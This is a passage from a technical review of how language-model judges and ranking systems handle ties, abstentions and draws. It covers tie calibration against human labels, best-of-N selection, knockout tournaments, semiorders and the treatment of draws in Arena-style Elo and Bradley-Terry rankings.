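| Ignore citation style, length and polish | 99.5 / 1.0% | 93.0 / 9.0% | 98.0 / 17.0% |
| Put correctness first, then use support to break ties | 99.0 / 1.0% | 98.5 / 28.5% | 99.0 / 21.0% |
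| Call a tie if both final answers are correct | 100.0 / 98.0% | 100.0 / 89.0% | 99.5 / 85.0% |

The judges declared too few ties with the first prompt. GPT-5.5 chose the vaguer answer with citations in 50.5% of comparisons on soft pairs, and the answer with citations in 85.8% of comparisons on equivalent pairs from the same source.

With the strictest prompt, all three judges declared far too many ties on moderate pairs, but that prompt told them to call a tie even if the answers differed in supporting detail. The fourth prompt is a fairer test because it told the judges to use such differences to break ties. Claude still declared a tie in at least one order on 42 of the 100 moderate pairs, and humans had tied only five of those (12%). DeepSeek did so on 33 pairs, of which humans had tied five (15%). Both rates are little better than the 9% expected from picking pairs at random. The figures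 also imply that 27 of Claude's 42 pairs were ties in one order but not the other.

A judge can be allowed to declare ties and still detect real differences. Under the third and fourth prompts, GPT-5.5 declared a tie on nearly all soft pairs and almost no moderate ones. The result seems to depend mainly on what the prompt allows to break a tie. On 50 pairs of financial calculations, Claude declared no ties under a reworded fourth prompt, but declared a tie on all 50 under a version that required one whenever the final answers matched.

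Zhao and colleagues also tried a two-step method. The judge first converts each answer into a list of facts, reasoning steps and missing support, leaving out the citations, and then compares the lists. This reduced ties on the moderate pairs to between 0% and 3.5% across five judges, at more than five times the cost of a single call. The first step lists missing support, which is the flaw the researchers planted, so natural pairs with less obvious differences would be a harder test.

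Comparing identical answers is a poor test of whether a judge uses ties well. Claude declared a tie in all 1,200 comparisons of identical text, but with the plain prompt it did so in only 48.8% of comparisons on the equivalent pairs. A DeepSeek judge in *The Format is the Filter* declared a tie in 95.8% of 4,000 comparisons of an answer with itself, yet favored the answer in the second slot when the answers differed.

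A judge can overuse ties even when it isn't told to ignore style. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, asked 12 open models to compare 13,952 pairs of arguments on debate topics and answer "A", "B" or "Tie". One model called up to 92% of the pairs ties, while human workers called about 14% to 18% ties. Only one worker labeled each pair, so the human rate depends on how readily each worker declared a tie.

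Raw agreement with humans is a poor guide to which judge is more useful in such a case. When asked to reason through a list of criteria, Mistral-7B matched the human label on 22.4% of pairs, compared with 35.8% for random labels, as would happen if it declared too many ties. Yet the ranking of arguments built from its labels correlated with the human ranking at 0.22. With the same kind of prompt, Mistral-22B matched humans on 42.1% of pairs, but its ranking had a correlation of −0.07. Ocampo and colleagues found that Mistral-22B chose argument B more often than humans did, which produced matches by chance without identifying the stronger arguments.

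### Comparisons that cannot be settled

Some comparisons can't be decided from the information in the prompt. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tests whether models identify such cases. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the open model OSS-120B received people's stated preferences and questions about them. The preferences determined the answers to only some of the questions.

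If someone ranks four items a, b, c, d from best to worst, the ranking doesn't show whether they would prefer a and d together or b and c together. In nearly every comparison of this kind, all four models chose the bundle with the single best item, even when that bundle had only one item and the other had twenty. Their answers rarely stated that this relied on an assumption, and counting those that did as correct barely changed the results.

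The models made different mistakes with incomplete rankings, where a preference between two items may or may not follow from a chain of other comparisons. Claude and Gemini often named a winner when no such chain existed, for instance by counting how many items each one beat. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B often stopped searching too early and declared two items incomparable when a chain existed.

Hosseini and colleagues then gave the models an explicit way to report that a question had no answer. They also tested matching problems, such as pairing people from two groups so that no two people would rather be with each other than with their assigned partners. Stricter versions of this problem sometimes have no solution.

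| Task | Option offered | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about stated preferences | "Not enough information to decide", in a multiple-choice list | Models recognized more unanswerable questions, with gains that varied by task |
| Comparing items in an incomplete ranking | The same | Helped Gemini, but Claude also chose it when the answer was determined |
| Constructing a matching | Return no solution | Models recognized more impossible problems, but also called more solvable ones impossible |
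| Choosing from a list of proposed matchings | "None of the above" | Average accuracy rose, but models used the option too rarely when nothing on the list was valid |

Letting the models write and run code eliminated the scale-related errors on questions that had an answer. The models always got the unanswerable questions about bundles and rankings wrong, because they wrote their assumptions into the programs.

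These are logic problems with provable answers, unlike a comparison of two essays. They still suggest that an option for missing information won't be enough by itself, because a model may not notice that anything is missing. This failure is harder to detect in a quality judgment, where there is usually no proof that the prompt lacked the necessary information. A developer who wants to know why a judge declines to choose should at least offer "equally good" and "cannot tell" as separate answers, as Christiano and colleagues did for human raters.

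### Checking a judge's ties against human ties

Before relying on a judge's ties, a developer should compare them with human ties on the same pairs. The pairs should resemble those the judge will see in use and include some with small but real differences, because identical answers and obvious errors are too easy to judge. The humans and the judge need the same definition of a tie, and at least two people should label each pair to measure how often people agree about ties.

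A judge can match the overall human tie rate without declaring ties on the same pairs as humans. If humans and the judge each tie 40 of 200 pairs, but only eight are the same pairs, the judge matches no more ties than would be expected from choosing 40 pairs at random. More useful measures are how often the judge declares a tie on pairs that humans tied, and how often it does so on pairs where humans agreed on a winner.

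The second figure matters more when real ties are rare. Suppose, for example, that 20% of pairs in use are like the soft pairs in the citation experiment, where a tie is right, and 80% are like the moderate pairs, where a tie is wrong. At its rates from that experiment, Claude would declare a tie on 26% of pairs with the third prompt, and 72% of those ties would be right. With the fourth prompt, it would declare a tie on 43% of pairs, and only 46% of those ties would be right. The fourth prompt produces slightly more true ties than the third, but three times as many false ones.

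The developer should run the check in both orders and count ties that appear in only one of them. High agreement between the orders is not reassuring by itself. *mimeo* (2026) points out that the agreement expected by chance depends on how often the judge uses each verdict. A judge that ignores the answers and randomly declares a tie 90% of the time and picks each side 5% of the time will agree with itself on 81.5% of swapped pairs on average.

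A hundred pairs with a clear human winner are enough to reveal a serious excess of ties but too few to measure a small one. If the judge declares a tie on nine of them, the 95% interval for its true tie rate runs from about 5% to 16%. The check applies only to the prompt and model that the developer tested. For example, moving from the third prompt to the fourth tripled Claude's ties on moderate pairs but did not change GPT-5.5's.

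## Choosing among candidates with a comparator that can abstain

In best-of-N selection, a language model generates N candidate answers to one prompt and the user gets the one the comparator ranks highest. The user must get an answer even if the comparator abstains, so the system needs another rule for choosing one. Abstaining therefore helps only when that rule chooses better than the comparator would have.

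### The cost of a wrong choice

Chow's rule counts every error as equally bad. When choosing among candidates, it makes more sense to measure regret, the value lost by picking the worse option. If A is better than B by $d$, picking B costs $d$. A comparator that errs as often as Bradley-Terry predicts picks B with probability $\sigma(-d)$, so its expected regret is

$$d\,\sigma(-d)$$

| True difference $d$ | Chance of error | Expected regret | Expected regret of a coin flip |
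|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 45% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1.3 | 21% | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.07 | 2.00 |

Regret is zero for equal options, because neither choice loses anything. It peaks at about 0.28 near $d=1.3$, then falls because errors become rare. The comparator's chance of error never exceeds 50%, so replacing it with a coin flip never lowers regret. A coin flip does almost as well for close pairs, but at $d=2$ its regret is four times the comparator's.

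Suppose the user can get a second opinion that is always right, at a penalty of 0.1. This is worthwhile only when the expected regret is above 0.1, which happens for gaps between about 0.23 and 3.5. Chow's rule with an abstention penalty of 0.1 would instead refer every pair with a gap below 2.20, including equal pairs. Using regret excludes the closest pairs and adds some with wider gaps, where errors are rare but cause larger losses.

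In practice, the user doesn't know $d$, and anyone who did would already know which option is better. At best, the comparator supplies an estimate with some uncertainty. If the estimated gap is $m$ and its error is normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, choosing by the sign of $m$ has an expected regret of

$$s\,\varphi(m/s) - |m|\,\Phi(-|m|/s)$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Take the two pairs from the discussion of abstention rules, one with rewards of 1.0 and 1.05, each uncertain by 0.1, and one with rewards of 3 and 1, each uncertain by 2. If these uncertainties are independent standard deviations, the expected regret is 0.03 for the first pair and 0.40 for the second. Only the second pair is worth a second opinion at a price of 0.1, the reverse of what a threshold on the gap would choose.

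### When close pairs are expensive

One assumption behind these results is that the difference between two candidates that determines the comparator's error rate is also the loss from choosing the worse one. This can fail when two answers about a medicine differ only in the position of a decimal point in the dose. A comparator may barely distinguish them and so err nearly half the time, even though the loss from an error is large. In such cases, the pairs that look closest are the best ones to refer.

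Another assumption is that the second opinion is always right. If it is wrong 10% of the time whatever the difference, and the user always follows it, its average benefit exceeds the 0.1 deducted for asking only when the difference is between about 0.31 and 1.65. Above 2.2, it does harm even with no deduction, because the comparator alone is wrong less than 10% of the time.

The errors may also be systematic. Suppose the worse answer is longer and the comparator adds 2 to that answer's reward for length. The chance of error becomes $\sigma(2-d)$. At a true difference of 2, the expected regret rises from 0.24 to 1.00, and at smaller differences choosing at random would be better than using the comparator. If length favors the better answer as often as the worse one, the comparator is still better than random choice on average, so choosing at random helps only if the user can identify the pairs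 where the bias favors the worse answer.

Repeated optimization makes such pairs more common. A training process that keeps the highest-scoring of many candidates tends to keep ones whose scores are too high, so the comparator overrates the kept candidates more often than it underrates them. Small losses also accumulate. A loss of 0.05 is too small to justify a check with a penalty of 0.1, but a hundred such losses in the same direction total 5.

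### Equal scores do not mean equal answers

The main evidence against abstaining too readily comes from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), which used 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four similar candidate answers each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the highest-scoring answer was selected, with ties broken at random. A reference score supplied with the data served as the measure of each answer's true quality.

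GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave equal scores to 66.5% of pairs of answers to the same prompt. The reference scores were equal for only 16.1% of pairs. Landesberg measured the result by recovery, the share the judge achieves of the possible improvement from choosing at random to always picking the best answer. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%, and it picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

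The usual check is correlation with the reference scores across all answers, which was 0.47. Much of that came from differences between prompts, since some prompts drew poor answers from every model. Best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, and within a prompt the correlation was 0.27.

Landesberg then tested whether GPT-5 could distinguish the tied answers when it saw them together. The model compared the answers in 7,000 pairs and could reply "A", "B" or "TIE" for each pair.

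| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tied pairs | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Accuracy, counting each tie as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

The scores tied on 3,662 pairs where the reference scores showed a difference. On these pairs, the direct comparison named a winner 97.9% of the time and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% on the smallest differences to 94.1% on the largest. Treating equal scores as abstentions and flipping a coin would have given the right answer on about half of these pairs.

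The prompt allowed a tie, so the judge was not strictly forced to choose. The result therefore shows that equal scores are a poor reason to abstain, but not what happens when a judge that would otherwise declare a tie has to choose.

Both recovery figures are almost exactly twice the method's accuracy minus one, which is what recovery would be if the two answers differed in value by the same amount in every pair. If the calculation did ignore the size of the differences, it probably understates the value that direct comparison recovered, since the judge was more accurate on pairs with larger differences. The sample also included 500 easy pairs in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful. If both methods judged all of these correctly, removing them would lower the two recovery figures to about 15% and 58%, so the easy pairs do not explain the improvement.

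Direct comparison did worse than scoring in other, smaller tests by Landesberg, in which the judge compared all six pairs among four candidates. Recovery fell from 26.2% with scores to 12.3% with comparisons for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. The comparisons used more than twice as many tokens. GPT-5's 79.8% is so far above its 21.0% in the main benchmark that the 40 prompts are almost certainly not typical. Even so, a developer should test the whole selection procedure, because better verdicts on single pairs may not produce better choices among four.

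Scoring every candidate first and directly comparing only those tied for first place would take less computation. The results on the 3,662 tied pairs suggest this could work, but the study did not test the full procedure.

### What to do after an abstention

Averaging repeated scores is another way to break ties. On 500 prompts, answers tied for the top score 99% of the time when GPT-5 scored each answer once, and 29% of the time when Landesberg averaged five scores. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. A simulated procedure that rescored only the top two candidates, and only when they were close, reached 51.0% with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

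Some ways of breaking ties are no better than guessing. When Landesberg recalibrated the scores of five judges using answer length as an extra input, many ties disappeared and recovery rose by 2.6 percentage points on average. But among pairs with different scores, agreement with the reference about which answer was better fell by 3.7 points, because length was a poor guide to quality.

A user can also refer the case to a human or a stronger judge. The expected gain from a perfect referral is

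$$P(\text{judge is wrong}) \times \text{average loss when it is wrong}$$

This is the same product as in the regret formula. Referring the prompts with the smallest margins between the two best candidates worked about as well as referring prompts at random. When a quarter of the prompts could be referred, average quality was 0.796 with the smallest-margin policy, 0.795 with random referral, and 0.834 with the best possible choice of prompts.

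Landesberg explains this partly by two effects that offset each other. On prompts with larger margins, the judge was wrong slightly less often, but its mistakes were often worse. A simpler explanation may account for most of the result. If the margin is zero on 99% of prompts, picking the prompts with the smallest margins is almost the same as picking at random. The experiment therefore does not show that small margins would be useless for a comparator with finer scores.

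Prompting the judge for a 95% interval along with each score worked better. Referring the prompts with the widest intervals raised average quality to 0.808 on the 500-prompt sample, compared with 0.798 for random referral and 0.836 for the best possible choice of prompts. The intervals were too narrow, containing the reference score only 74% of the time, but the expected gain from referral was still 3.6 times as large for the fifth of prompts with the widest intervals as for the fifth with the narrowest. Variation across repeated scores was about as useful as interval width.

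Referring a tie to a reviewer also helped more when the scores were low. When the top candidates tied, a referral gained 0.124 if the average score was below 70, but only 0.052 if it was above 90. A reviewer's time is therefore better spent on ties among weak answers than on ties among excellent ones, perhaps because one of the weak answers is more likely to be much better than the rest.

If the budget doesn't allow a referral, the user should normally take the comparator's best guess. Flipping a coin or using a secondary criterion such as cost works well when there is positive evidence that the options are nearly equal.

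### Tournaments with a "no preference" vote

A group of judges can still reach a decision when some members abstain. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) uses such a group in a knockout tournament called APT. With eight candidates, seven matchups produce a winner. In each matchup, five language models compare two solutions, each on its own criterion, such as logical soundness or factual accuracy. Each model can return "no preference" if both solutions are equally good or equally flawed.

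The procedure for each matchup is:

1. Show each judge the two solutions in both orders.
2. If its two answers agree, count them as one vote or one abstention.
3. If they disagree, give the vote to one of the two solutions at random.
4. Advance the solution with more votes, ignoring abstentions.
5. If the votes are equal or everyone abstains, flip a coin.

A single vote can therefore decide a matchup when the other four judges abstain. This makes sense when the judges apply different criteria. A judge that checks units has no basis for choosing between two solutions without units, and its abstention should not count against the solution with the better logic.

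Step 3 is harder to justify. Suppose one judge has a stable preference, a second reverses its answer when the order changes, and the other three abstain. The second judge's random vote opposes the stable preference half the time, creating a tie, and the coin flip goes against the stable preference in half of those cases, so it loses 25% of the time. If order-dependent answers counted as abstentions, the stable preference would always win.

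Guan and Du tested APT with three models as generators on competition mathematics, difficult multiple-choice questions and two chess tasks. APT had the best result in 14 of 15 settings. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with GPT-5.2 as the generator and GPT-5-mini as the judge. In the "approvals" column, the same five judges approve or reject each solution separately, and the solution with the most approvals wins. In the "general judge" column, a judge without a specific criterion votes five times in each matchup.

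| Task | Most common answer | Approvals | General judge, tournament | APT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME mathematics | 66.0 | 78.0 | 69.3 | 82.7 |
| HMMT mathematics | 26.9 | 36.6 | 31.2 | 39.8 |
| Multiple choice | 12.0 | 12.7 | 11.0 | 15.0 |
| Legal chess moves | 52.7 | 62.0 | 61.7 | 70.0 |

Guan and Du tested APT's advantage over approvals for statistical significance in ten settings and found it significant in seven. But the tournament with a general judge did worse than approvals in nine of those ten, so comparing solutions side by side was not enough to improve the selection. The separate criteria also mattered, which fits the mixed results for direct comparison in Landesberg's tests.

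None of the experiments removed the "no preference" option, so its contribution is unknown. A useful test would keep the five criteria and make each judge choose a winner in every matchup.

The knockout format also loses some accuracy. On the chess task with GPT-5.2, the majority of judges picked the correct solution in 87.9% of matchups between a correct and an incorrect one. If only one candidate is correct and the matchups are independent, that candidate has a 68% chance of surviving three rounds. Comparing every pair and choosing the candidate with the most wins took 28 matchups instead of seven, but it raised accuracy from 70.0% to 75.7%, close to the 80% of problems for which a correct candidate existed.

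### Do verdicts on equal pairs matter?

When every candidate is compared with every other, the comparator's verdicts on pairs of equally good candidates can be arbitrary without harming the final choice. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, prove this for a setting where each answer is either good or bad. They train a comparator only on pairs with one good and one bad answer. At selection time, they have it name a winner in every pair and choose the answer with the most wins.

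Suppose there are $G$ good answers and $B$ bad ones, and that the comparator is right on every mixed pair. Each good answer beats all $B$ bad ones, so it has at least $B$ wins. A bad answer can beat only the other bad ones, so it has at most $B-1$ wins. The answer with the most wins is therefore good, whatever the comparator does with equal pairs.

However, the margin can be as small as one win. With one good answer and seven bad ones, the good answer has seven wins, and a bad answer that beats all the other bad ones has six. If the comparator's only mistake is to prefer that bad answer to the good one, the bad answer leads seven wins to six.

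If the comparator can declare ties on equal pairs, with no points for either side, the good answer starts with seven wins and every bad answer with none. After one mistake the good answer still leads by six to one, and it would take six mistakes for a bad answer to draw level. Ties can therefore make a selection more reliable even though the verdicts they replace carried no information. The benefit depends on the comparator recognizing equal pairs, because a tie on a mixed pair takes a win away from the good answer.

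Hanneke and colleagues also calculate that if at least a third of a generator's answers to every prompt are good, 12 candidates and enough training data keep the chance of a bad choice to at most 5%. The theorem treats each answer as either good or bad, which limits how well it applies to chatbot answers, since their quality can differ by many small degrees.

### Ties that add up

Ties declared below a threshold are not transitive, a problem that does not arise when there are only two levels of quality. Suppose a comparator declares a tie whenever two options differ by 1 or less. If three versions of an answer are worth 0, 0.8 and 1.6, the second ties with both of the others, but the third beats the first.

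Duncan Luce described this pattern in 1956 and called such an ordering a semiorder. His example was a series of cups of coffee, each with slightly more sugar than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighboring cups, but the first and the last taste quite different.

This matters when a developer improves a product step by step, comparing each new version only with the current one. If the developer accepts only clear wins, a series of improvements of 0.8 never starts, because each one looks like a tie. If the developer also accepts ties, ten steps that each make the product worse by 0.8 can all pass, for a total loss of 8 that no single comparison would reveal.

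Noise makes both problems less severe. Under Rao-Kupper with a threshold of 1, an improvement of 0.8 wins 45% of the time, ties 41% and loses 14%. The table shows the average change in value per proposed version if every proposal is 0.8 better or 0.8 worse than the current version. In the second row, the judge has no tie option and picks a version based on even the slightest difference it detects.

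| Rule | Half of proposals are better | One in ten is better |
|---|---|---|
| Accept clear wins only | +0.12 | −0.07 |
| Force a choice | +0.15 | −0.17 |
| Accept wins and ties | +0.12 | −0.33 |

A forced choice is best when good and bad proposals are equally common. When most proposals would make the product worse, as is likely once it is good, accepting only clear wins does the least damage. All three rules lose value in that case, so one noisy comparison per change is not a sufficient check.

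### Comparing with a fixed reference

The developer can stop slow decline by also comparing each new version with a fixed earlier version, the reference. In the noise-free example, the first new version is 0.8 worse than the reference and ties with it. The second is 1.6 worse, so the comparator labels it a clear loss and the developer rejects it. The current version can therefore never be more than 1 worse than the reference.

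The same comparison also keeps small improvements from being lost. The developer provisionally accepts versions that tie with the current one. After two improvements of 0.8 each, the new version clearly beats the reference and becomes the new reference.

The developer should replace the reference only after a clear win. Replacing it after a tie would bring back the original problem, because the reference could then drift downward too. But if the developer never replaced it, large losses could go unnoticed. Once the current version is 8 better than the reference, it could lose 6 of that lead and still win easily.

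If the judge is noisy, the developer should repeat the comparison before replacing the reference. Under the same Rao-Kupper model, a version that is 0.8 worse wins a single comparison 14% of the time, but it wins at least three of five 2% of the time. A version that is 1.6 better wins at least three of five 76% of the time. Repetition does not correct a systematic bias. If the judge prefers long answers, each version can clearly beat the reference by being longer than the last, without being better.

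Choosing from a fixed set of candidates is easier, because the order of comparisons and how ties are treated can limit the loss. The table gives the largest possible loss with eight candidates and a noise-free comparator that declares a tie when two candidates differ by 1 or less.

| Procedure | Comparisons | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Go through the list, replacing the current choice only after a clear win | 7 | 1 |
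| Go through the list, replacing it after a win or a tie | 7 | 7 |
| Knockout tournament, coin flip after a tie | 7 | 3 |
| Compare all pairs, choose the most wins | 28 | 1 |

The first procedure works because the best candidate is compared with the current choice at some point. Either it wins and stays, or it ties with a choice that is at most 1 worse, and any later change is an improvement. In the knockout tournament, the best candidate can lose a coin flip to one that is 1 worse, which can then lose to another that is 1 worse than itself. If this happens in each of three rounds, the winner is 3 worse than the best candidate. APT uses this format, but its judges are noisy and its losses are usually far from the worst case.

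### Finding a favorite among thousands of items

For a large database, even one comparison per item is too many to ask of a person. *Finding Favourite Tuples on Data Streams with Provably Few Comparisons* (Zhang, Tatti and Gionis, 2023) gives an algorithm that finds a good item while letting the user declare close pairs tied. It assumes each item is a list of numbers, such as a computer's price, speed and disk capacity, and the user's value for an item is a weighted sum of these numbers with unknown weights. It also assumes the user declares a tie whenever two values differ by $\tau$ or less, and otherwise always picks the better item.

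The algorithm works through the items in random order:

1. It sorts a sample of items by asking the user to compare them. An item that ties with one already in the sorted list joins that item's group.
2. It uses the sorted groups to rule out other items without asking. For example, if the user prefers one computer to another that is slower but otherwise identical, the algorithm can infer that speed has a positive weight.
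3. When the sample can rule out a large enough share of a test pool, the algorithm starts a new sample from the items that remain.
4. At the end, the user compares the best items from all the samples.

The semiorder problem appears in the second step, where members of neighboring groups may be in the wrong order because an item can be up to $\tau$ better or worse than the representative it tied with. The algorithm therefore relies only on the order of groups at least two places apart. Their representatives differ by more than $2\tau$, so every member of the higher group is better than every member of the lower one.

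If the best item has a value of 1, the algorithm guarantees a choice that is worse by at most

$$\varepsilon + 2\tau$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance that the user sets. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\tau=0.01$, the loss is at most 0.12. Ties add only $2\tau$ however many comparisons the user makes, so they do not accumulate as they can in step-by-step improvement.

The number of comparisons is harder to control. It grows with the logarithm of the number of items and slightly faster than linearly with the size of the largest set of items that all tie with one another. If that set includes most of the database, the guarantee no longer usefully limits the number of comparisons. If every pair ties, however, every item is within $\tau$ of the best, so the user could pick any of them.

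Even without ties, the constants in the bound are large. For the biggest dataset in the experiments, with a million cars and 21 attributes, they imply tens of millions of comparisons, while going through the list once would take about a million. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the number of comparisons grows than for predicting how many a user will face. In simulations, Zhang and colleagues found that the algorithm worked well when $\tau$ was 0.01 or less. Larger thresholds increased both the number of comparisons and the computing time. They leave noisy answers to future work.

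## Ranking systems from comparisons that include draws

Public rankings compare whole chatbots instead of single answers. The best-known is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, where visitors type a question and see answers from two anonymous chatbots. They can vote for the better answer, call a tie or, as the site has described it, decide that neither answer is good enough. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the chatbots are anonymous count towards the ranking. Studies of these votes usually call a tie a draw.

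### From votes to ratings

The Elo system, which comes from chess, updates two ratings after every game. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings, A's expected score and its new rating are

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}, \qquad R_A \leftarrow R_A + K(y-E_A)$$

where $y$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a draw, and $K$ is the size of the update step. The expected score is Bradley-Terry's win probability on a different scale, with a reward gap of 1 equal to about 174 points.

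Under Elo, a system rated 1300 has an expected score of 0.76 against one rated 1100. Its rating rises by 0.24 of the step size if it wins and falls by 0.26 of the step size if it draws. With a step size of 32 points, a draw moves about 8 points from the stronger system to the weaker one. A draw between equally rated systems changes neither rating.

Elo ratings depend on the order of the games, so *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) also fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once, counting each draw as half a win for each side. Arena uses Bradley-Terry too, and LMArena has published the code.

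Counting a draw as half a win pulls ratings closer together, as half labels do in training. Suppose A beats B in 76% of decided votes, but 35% of all votes are draws. A's average score is then 0.67, and the rating gap settles at 122 points instead of the 200 that the decided votes alone would give. If all pairs draw equally often, this compresses the whole ranking but usually doesn't change the order.

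### Ignoring the draws

In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned whether a draw means that two chatbots are equally good. They used three Arena datasets, with 106,000 battles between text chatbots, 24,000 between search systems and 30,000 between models that read images. Between 30% and 40% of the battles were draws.

They went through each dataset in order, predicting every outcome from the current ratings before updating them. They predicted a draw if the two systems' expected scores were close enough. They then repeated the process without updating the ratings after draws, but still counted draws when measuring accuracy.

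Ignoring draws improved accuracy by 1 to 3% in relative terms, according to the paper's abstract. The average gain was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for an online form of Bradley-Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2, and 0.5% for TrueSkill. The last two systems also track how uncertain each rating is. These gains are small; on the image data, for example, Bradley-Terry's accuracy rose from 46.96% to 47.46%. Skipping the same number of updates at random had almost no effect, so the gain did not come from making fewer updates.

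But it may have come partly from the step size. Half-credit draws shrink the real gap between two ratings, but each win or loss still moves the ratings about as far as before, so random movements are larger relative to the gap. A smaller step would correct this. For closely rated systems with 35% draws, keeping the draws and cutting the step by 35% should work about as well as ignoring the draws. Tang and colleagues describe tuning the margin for predicting a draw, but not the step.

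Elo's results fit this explanation. Elo and online Bradley-Terry use the same update apart from scale and the handling of draws, yet Elo was typically 3.6 percentage points less accurate than the other systems. Its step size was probably too large, and it gained the most from ignoring draws.

In the study's second experiment, GPT-4.1 scored 3,000 questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions as in other battles, and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The most subjective questions produced fewer draws, but most other scores made no significant difference. The difference between the two chatbots' ratings barely predicted draws.

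### Easy questions or close systems?

Lee found that closely matched chatbots tied more often. The median tie rate was 11.4% among pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decided votes, and 21.1% among pairs in which the stronger chatbot won at most 60% of decided votes. The correlation between a pair's tie rate and its winning margin was −0.575.

Both findings can be true, because the chance of a draw may depend on the question as well as on the two chatbots. But Tang and colleagues tested closeness directly on all 106,000 text battles and found that it had almost no effect.

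The most likely explanation is that nearly all of Tang and colleagues' battles were close. In their text data, the rating systems correctly predicted the winner of only about 61% of decided battles. In Lee's data, the stronger chatbot in a pair with the median margin won 82%. If voters follow the Rao-Kupper model and equal systems draw 35% of the time, the model predicts 34% draws when the stronger system wins 61% of decided votes, and 26% when it wins 82%. A study of close battles should therefore find that the draw rate barely changes with the rating difference. In the tenth of battles with the largest rating differences, Tang and colleagues did find that draws were 4 to 11% less likely.

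The same model fits Lee's figures fairly well. If equal systems tie 21% of the time, it predicts 14% for a pair with the median margin, not far above the 11.4% Lee found. But his evidence is more limited, because the main analysis had only 34 pairs and six of them were close. With 34 pairs, a correlation of −0.575 has a 95% interval from about −0.76 to −0.29.

This doesn't explain why the overall tie rate is 11.4% in one study and over 30% in the other. One possible reason is that the studies differ in whether they count "both answers are bad" votes as ties.

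When systems at the top of a ranking are close, a draw probably reflects the question more than the systems. Such draws can still be worth counting. If most of a product's users ask easy questions, frequent draws correctly indicate that the choice of chatbot matters little to them.

### When the treatment of draws changes the order

With only two systems, most ways of handling ties produce the same leader. In the earlier example of 42 wins, 28 losses and 30 ties, A leads whether an evaluator drops the ties or counts each as half a win. A also leads under the Davidson and Rao-Kupper models, because they treat the two systems symmetrically. The leader changes only if ties count as losses for A, which leaves it with 42%.

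Lee also tried this last treatment, counting ties against whichever model came first in a fixed order. It cut the margin at the low end of his sample to 0.093, lower than half votes did, and raised the estimated number of judgments needed to 385. He calls this the worst case, but it enlarges the margin whenever the first model is weaker.

With three or more systems, the common treatments of draws can produce different rankings. Suppose A and B have each faced C 100 times but have never faced each other. A has 60 wins, 30 losses and 10 draws, and B has 40 wins, 15 losses and 45 draws. The table gives their leads over C in Elo points.

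| Treatment of draws | A's lead | B's lead | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 120 | 170 | B |
| Half a win for each side | 108 | 89 | A |
| Count them against A and B | 70 | −70 | A |
| Davidson, one tie parameter for all pairs | 152 | 125 | A |
| Davidson, a separate tie parameter for each pair | 120 | 170 | B |

The last row matches the first because ties do not affect the odds of winning versus losing in Davidson's model, as *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) also points out. If each pair has its own tie parameter, draws contain no information about who is better.

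Whether to drop the draws depends on why B and C draw so often. If B and C got easier questions than other pairs, their draws are a poor guide to B's strength, and dropping them is fairer. If all pairs got the same questions, the draws suggest that B is close to C in strength. Giving every system the same questions and opponents avoids the problem.

The method of handling draws may not change the ranking in practice. *ORAV* (2026), a benchmark for systems that generate video with sound, ranked the systems in 12 ways and got the same order every time. The variations included half credit, Davidson and Rao-Kupper, but all three treat a draw as evidence that two systems are close. The benchmark also tried excluding verdicts that changed with the order of presentation, but it did not try dropping every draw.

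Rankings are more fragile when the leaders are very close. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing 0.003% of the votes, chosen to have the largest effect, can change the top model on Chatbot Arena. A new rule for draws affects a far larger share of the votes, though it isn't designed to move a particular system.

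Since May 2026, Arena's ranking has also included votes from ordinary chat sessions that the site turns into battles (Arena, *Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). Arena discards these votes if the user skips the choice, so none of them are draws. If draws elsewhere get half credit, the new votes will tend to show a wider gap between the same two chatbots than the old votes did. The new votes also come from longer and harder prompts, so a change in a chatbot's score could be due to either the lack of draws or the different prompts.

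### How many draws can a ranking tolerate?

In *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) added artificial ties to comparisons of five text generators. They raised the chance of a tie from 0 to 100%, one percentage point at a time, and ran 1,000 trials at each step. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model that counted a tie as half a win for each system. The rankings kept a correlation of 0.8 with a ranking based on average scores, even when half of the outcomes were ties.

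A correlation of 0.8 still allows important mistakes. If it is a Spearman rank correlation, which the paper uses elsewhere, two separate pairs of neighbors among five systems could be swapped, and one of those pairs could be the top two. The ties were also artificial, and at each step every pair had the same probability of a tie. Real ties can be more common for some systems than for others, as in the example with A, B and C. Levtsov and Ustalov add that the result depends on how close the systems are and on the number of comparisons.

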